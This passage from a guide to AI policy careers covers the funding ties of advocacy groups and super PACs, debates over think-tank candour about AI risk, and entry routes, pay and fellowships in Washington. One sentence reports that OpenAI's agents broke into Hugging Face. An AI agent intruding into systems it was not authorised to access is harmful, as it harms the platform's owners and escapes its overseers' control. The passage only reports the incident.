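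Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names its main supporters, who include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network (set up by eBay's founder), Inclusive Abundance Action, and several individuals, among them ARI's two founders. ARI refuses foreign money and says it runs independently of its donors.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, has a second role in AI politics. He left a university presidency in May 2025 to lead ARI full time, and that year he also co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). The group is a 501(c)(4) tied to several super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Carson leads the super PAC that supports Democrats, according to the election-money tracker *Public First* (Citation Needed). He held both roles during the campaign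 year. He addressed a Senate committee in March as ARI's president (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026), and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quoted him in June as co-founder of Public First Action.

Anthropic's two gifts would equal half of that $80 million. Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million in July, on the same condition as the first, that none of the money be used to influence any candidate's election. ARI takes no corporate money, but its president also helps run a political network whose largest known donor is an AI company. The two organisations are separate, and Anthropic is not among the donors ARI names, but critics can still point to the overlap. A Washington Post story in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* describes how, in August 2026, Carson led a call for the government to investigate OpenAI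 after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was reason enough to ask for an investigation, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and a sceptical aide might ask Carson about that.

Public First Action does not disclose its other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from people whose names voters could not learn had passed through it to the super PACs. Transformer found this ironic because the group campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, and one man who had given openly to a super PAC said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The opposing network, Leading the Future, named its super PAC's donors, but it also funds a group that keeps its donors secret. Anthropic's condition did not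 bind its employees. Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million in donations from them to Public First's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The network spent the most on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $15 million backing him and that he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Citation Needed shows the network spending $15.6 million in support of Democrats and $6.5 million in support of Republicans, so a Republican office may be warier of an ARI lobbyist than ARI's bipartisan aims would suggest. ARI's own political fund, ARI PAC, is much smaller. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it gave $107,000 to candidates and committees in the year to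 3 June, with recipients in both parties.

### Should think tanks be open about their fears?

Some people at think tanks worry that AI could cause a catastrophe but avoid saying so publicly. Green-Lowe thinks that trying to pass for an ordinary think tank doesn't work, because lawmakers who are fooled have no special reason to call that think tank in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have a reason to distrust the think tank.

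Segerie makes a similar complaint in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He says that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. His own think tank, CeSIA, removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers an error. He also describes a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. It named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA argued for naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. Segerie's main argument is that a recommendation is fragile when the officials who adopt it do not know the reason for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

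Moss defends discretion. He tests an idea privately with officials long before he publishes anything, and warns that an outsider who talks too openly can lose a contact for good. He admits that he has kept some things private needlessly and revealed others he should have kept quiet.

Segerie partly agrees. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious institution, and he thinks it can make sense to hold back in a first meeting. He suggests that some organisations work quietly on the inside while others speak bluntly from outside. A cautious think tank can also invite a speaker who will say what it won't. He adds that speaking frankly is less risky than it used to be. By mid-2026, 39 members of Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it.

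The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of secrecy. Moss keeps quiet about whom he has advised, while Green-Lowe and Segerie object to people hiding what they believe. Even CAIP refused to name the offices that had accepted its edits, calling that "a serious breach of DC norms". A researcher can keep her memos private and still say publicly what worries her, as Alstott did at RAND. He circulated his private plan and also told a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

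They do disagree about whether speaking frankly reduces access, and there is little evidence to settle it. CAIP got hundreds of meetings while being open about its fears, which suggests that Congress does not shut out people who talk about catastrophe. But a half-hour meeting takes little of an office's time, and nobody knows how many more offices would have taken CAIP's advice if it had sounded more conventional. Segerie's experience comes mostly from Europe and international bodies, where he says purely advocacy organisations hit a "glass ceiling". A new employee may have no say anyway, since the employer usually decides how frank its publications will be.

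### Who pays the advisers?

Career advisers have conflicts of interest too. 80,000 Hours shares its main funder, Coefficient Giving, with several of the employers it recommends. A newcomer could read an 80,000 Hours guide, win a Horizon fellowship at CSET and then take a job at ARI, and all of these organisations have received money from Moskovitz's foundations. Because these foundations have backed both think tanks and advocacy groups, 80,000 Hours has little financial reason to prefer one kind to the other. The greater danger is that it overlooks employers outside this circle that work on AI policy with different priorities. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Algorithmic Justice League were among the groups that held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights in September 2023.

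The other advisers have interests that match their advice. Horizon depends on government offices and think tanks to host its fellows, so it has reason to defend quiet, trusted relationships. When Green-Lowe wrote that the field needed more open campaigning, he was asking donors to save a group that campaigned openly. Segerie admits that he runs a think tank that does the kind of work he wants funders to support.

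## What does each job give you for the next one?

Most people in AI policy will hold several of these jobs, so it matters how much career capital each one provides, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help with the next. 80,000 Hours advises beginners to put career capital ahead of immediate influence, even if the job has little to do with AI. An intern in Congress mostly answers phones, but learns how an office works and gets to know people who will move up. Todd Moss, a former State Department official, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that some people he knew as congressional interns are now very influential, and that he had been trading jokes and news with them for ten years.

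| | Usual way in | What it teaches | Job security | Easiest next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Think tank** | Internship, open competition, or a fellowship that pays the salary | Writing for officials, a subject, who does what in Washington | Fair, but tied to grants | Congress, graduate school, sometimes a political post |
| **Congress** | Internship, campaign work or fellowship | How bills pass, negotiation, many subjects at once | Low, because it depends on elections | Agencies, think tanks, advocacy |
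| **Federal agency** | Slow formal application, or a fellowship | How rules work in practice | Once high, weaker since 2025 | Other agencies, think tanks, contractors such as RAND |
| **Advocacy group** | Experience in politics, communications or lobbying | Persuasion and coalition-building | Depends on donors | Other advocacy, lobbying, communications |

### Think tanks

Almost nobody spends a whole career in think tanks. Junior researchers typically leave after two or three years because there are few mid-level jobs. Think tanks raise money project by project, which pays for assistants and a few well-known experts but rarely for steady jobs in between. The top jobs usually go to people who have served in government.

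A first job often involves less research than its title suggests. A research associate may book a senior fellow's travel, track grants and organise events. Some of this support work is useful preparation for government, where even fairly senior analysts spend much of their time drafting notes and talking points for their bosses. Some think tanks also have juniors ghostwrite for senior scholars, which is a worse problem because it leaves the juniors with no published work to show the next employer. Applicants can ask whether junior staff are credited for what they write.

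A junior think tank researcher also sees more of how Washington works than most beginners do. They meet officials, aides and researchers from many organisations and learn which office has authority over what, while a new congressional aide may spend months on constituents' letters.

The most valuable of these contacts may be a sponsor, someone who recommends a junior colleague for jobs rather than giving advice as a mentor does. A sponsor who takes a post in a new administration sometimes brings a junior colleague along into an entry-level political job.

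Think tanks have supplied many senior officials. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of the State Department's assistant secretaries came from think tanks. By January 2018, at least 66 current and former Heritage Foundation employees had joined the first Trump administration. By 2021, the Biden administration had appointed more than 100 former think tank employees. But these figures mostly cover well-connected people whose side had just won an election. They don't show how many research assistants joined them in government, or how many research assistants waited for a sponsor who never got a post.

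Think tank jobs are hard to get. Some graduates of leading universities have applied for months without success. Employers care a great deal about writing, and a short policy piece makes a better sample than an academic paper. Moss, who heads a think tank, asks applicants three questions and reads the answers without seeing names or CVs, because he found that favouring famous universities made his choices worse. He also asks what job they would like in ten years. The best answers name an ambitious but attainable government post, even though this means he is hiring people who plan to leave.

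### Government

According to 80,000 Hours, three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper and more practical knowledge than three years at a think tank. Staffers have to find votes, handle lobbyists and settle for what can pass, and the people they deal with go on to jobs all over Washington. Most congressional jobs require few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours also recommends junior think tank jobs as preparation for Congress, and many junior staffers come from think tanks.

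Congressional staff start on low pay and often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. Think tank staff work 40 to 60 hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research*, a profile based partly on interviews with three employees. Congressional staff can also lose their jobs when their boss loses an election or retires.

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job in the executive branch, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. People with a strong record elsewhere can enter at a higher level, so it often makes sense to finish a degree or work in Congress for a few years first. Agency hiring is also slow, and applicants may wait months for a reply.

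#### Weaker job protection

A civil service job used to offer more security than the alternatives, but that has changed since 2025. That year President Trump ordered the closure of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a long-standing route into agencies for people with new graduate degrees, and the State Department laid off staff in July. In June 2026 the president moved about 8,000 career posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. The people in them are now effectively at-will employees, whom the government can dismiss without most of the usual protections. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reports that agencies had one week to reclassify the posts. The White House says the change will improve accountability, according to Hunt (2026), in *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*.

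The order covers only eight thousand posts in a workforce of about three million, but they are jobs that the administration considers policy-related, which are the ones someone interested in AI policy would want. They include posts at the Defense and State departments. Wagner (2026) found in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the administration has published little about the others, so outsiders cannot easily tell which they are. Applicants can at least read the job advertisement closely, since agencies had begun by August to label some new jobs as at-will or as planned for the new category, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*.

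The administration has also begun to hire political appointees under another new category, Schedule G (Newhouse, 2026, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*), which creates more openings for its supporters. In a survey of former civil servants who were laid off or removed, 87% said they would or might return to government (Heckman, 2026, *Here’s how the Trump administration may face pushback from a Democrat-controlled Congress*).

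#### The January 2027 turnover

Some former federal employees may find work in Congress. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* that lawmakers and experts on Congress are encouraging them to apply. They argue that people who have worked in agencies know how to oversee agencies.

Control of the committees changes in January, so Democrats are hiring while many Republican committee aides will need new jobs. Macagnone (2026) says in *Now hiring* that the Democrats particularly need lawyers to investigate the Trump administration. Arya Hariharan, formerly a chief oversight counsel in the Senate, warned recruits that they would "not sleep very much" and that opponents would check every footnote. Congress has not yet settled the committees' budgets, which will determine how many people they can keep. Few of these jobs will be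 about AI alone, but an investigator who understands it should be useful to committees that plan to question AI companies.

#### Citizenship, clearances and party

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Green card holders can work in some congressional offices, though those jobs are harder for them to get. Many think tanks and advocacy groups employ non-citizens.

Most White House jobs, and many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy, also require a security clearance, which makes its holder more attractive for other jobs that need one. Only citizens can get a clearance. The background check can take from a few months to more than a year, so 80,000 Hours suggests applying at least nine months before the intended start. Current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant, and that includes marijuana even in states that allow it, because federal law still bans it. Past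 drug use and some foreign ties can also cause problems.

Party ties are harder to undo. Few congressional staff switch parties. Donating to a candidate or belonging to a partisan student group can help someone with one party and hurt them with the other. Either may also rule them out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Working for a partisan think tank carries a similar risk. People who are unsure of their politics can keep more options open at a nonpartisan think tank or in the civil service.

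### Advocacy groups

Moving from government into advocacy is easier than the reverse, according to 80,000 Hours. Advocacy groups want people who have been lobbied on a bill themselves. Both lobbyists that Americans for Responsible Innovation named in 2024 had been Senate aides. An advocate who applies to an agency, by contrast, has a public record of taking sides, which can count against them.

Beginners have few ways into advocacy. The former CAIP researcher who wrote about the group's closure says that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience. Research has fellowships to train newcomers, but advocacy has no established equivalent. Without a job, newcomers can't build the record they need to be hired. Advocacy groups told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes struggle to find great candidates as they grow, but they are short of experienced people, so this doesn't help recent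 graduates much.

80,000 Hours suggests spending a year as a legislative staffer, or in lobbying, public relations or journalism, before applying. It considers government or legislative staff experience the most useful. Campaigning on another issue, such as consumer protection or animal welfare, teaches many of the same skills. People can also test whether they like the work by volunteering for an election campaign or a grassroots group in their spare time.

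Advocacy jobs can be insecure. CAIP ran out of money in 2025, two years after it started, and its staff lost their jobs. An applicant should ask how many months of funding a group has and how many donors provide it.

### Fellowships and pay

Fellowships can get around several of these barriers. The best known in this field is the Horizon fellowship, which pays for one or two years of full-time work, according to a 2026 notice from Rutgers. In a job advertisement on Misujob, Horizon reports that more than 80 fellows had taken up posts since 2022, that another 35 were due to start in 2026, and that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service careers. That is a good record, but Horizon chooses applicants who were already likely to succeed, so the fellowship deserves only part of the credit. Horizon does not place people in advocacy groups.

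Outside funding matters most in Congress, where starting pay is low. One two-year House fellowship for veterans and military families pays $56,000 to $68,000, according to FreshGovJobs' *Green & Gold Congressional Aide* (2026). Horizon fellows' pay does not depend on an office's salary budget during their placement, but a fellow who stayed on permanently would move to the office's pay scale.

Other programmes are shorter or more specialised:

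- **TechCongress** also pays its fellows while they work in Congress, and 80,000 Hours recommends it as a quick way in.
- **The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship** lasted three months in summer 2026 and paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, according to Rutgers. Over a full year those rates would come to roughly $65,000 and $95,000. Fellows could work remotely, which makes it easier to try policy work before moving to Washington.
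- **Horizon's Career Accelerator** is a nine-month online programme with a mentor and training, described in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).
- **The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship**, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, is an option for people on the right. Some participants in Horizon's summer workshop have gone on to it, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

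### Who suits which job?

Think tanks suit people who can work on one question for months and then summarize the answer in a page. Someone who most enjoys perfecting scholarly details may be happier at a university. Many think tank researchers are introverts, though senior ones have to raise money and speak in public. Moss looks for curiosity and humility and has little interest in people who want to "pontificate about their expertise".

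Congress needs people who can switch subjects several times a day with little guidance and stay pleasant with visitors. White House work is similar, with more pressure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says the pace can change from one moment to the next. Agencies have more room for technical specialists, but even there a good argument is seldom enough. Moss says anyone who walks into a meeting without knowing what everyone else thinks has lost. People who dislike this kind of preparation will probably be frustrated in any part of government.

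Advocates need thick skin, because companies with far more money will work against them and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. They also need to like people. An advocate may argue for the same bill on grounds of child safety in the morning and competition with China in the afternoon. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone who would resent adjusting the message like this, or settling for small gains, probably won't enjoy the job.

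### How long should you prepare?

Career capital takes time to build, and the most important decisions about AI may come soon. 80,000 Hours says that people who expect those decisions within three to five years should focus on AI sooner. It suggests a short or part-time master's, a fellowship that leads quickly to a real job, or a post in Congress rather than a long degree. An American PhD can take more than six years, so a student who started one now could finish after those decisions had been made.

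The longer someone prepares, the more effective the preparation has to make them to be worth it. Suppose the important decisions will be spread evenly over the next four years, and a person contributes nothing while preparing. One year of preparation leaves three years of work, so it has to make the person a third more effective. Two years would have to double their effectiveness, and three would have to quadruple it. A year spent learning how Congress works could easily make someone a third more effective, but a three-year course is unlikely to make anyone four times as effective.

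Decisions rarely arrive so evenly. If most of them come in a rush in the fourth year, someone who spends the early years preparing will miss few of them, whereas a beginner will miss any that come next spring with or without preparation. 80,000 Hours thinks some preparation is still worthwhile unless a person is highly confident that AI as capable as humans is about to arrive. It also says people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful. 80,000 Hours has a reason to be encouraging, since it wants more people to enter the field, but Moss agrees. He works on nuclear power, says he knows nothing about nuclear engineering, and sees no need to become an expert first because policymakers can always call one.

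Some government offices cannot wait for people to prepare. In July 2026 Horizon opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for technical experts because the government lacked staff who understood AI and cybersecurity (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). An engineer with those skills may lose more by spending two years on a policy degree than by starting work with gaps in their knowledge of government.

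The best preparation is usually a job that also does some good. A junior staffer contributes to bills while learning, and so does a think tank assistant whose research reaches a committee. Waiting for the ideal opening can mean a long delay. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowships closed in August 2026, so someone who missed that deadline could not start until 2028 if Horizon keeps the same calendar.

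If timelines are as short as three years, a new graduate does not have time to build up ten years' experience for advocacy, and will probably be useful sooner in Congress or at a think tank. A former Senate aide or campaign manager, however, could join an advocacy group now and learn about AI on the job. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much technical knowledge they need.
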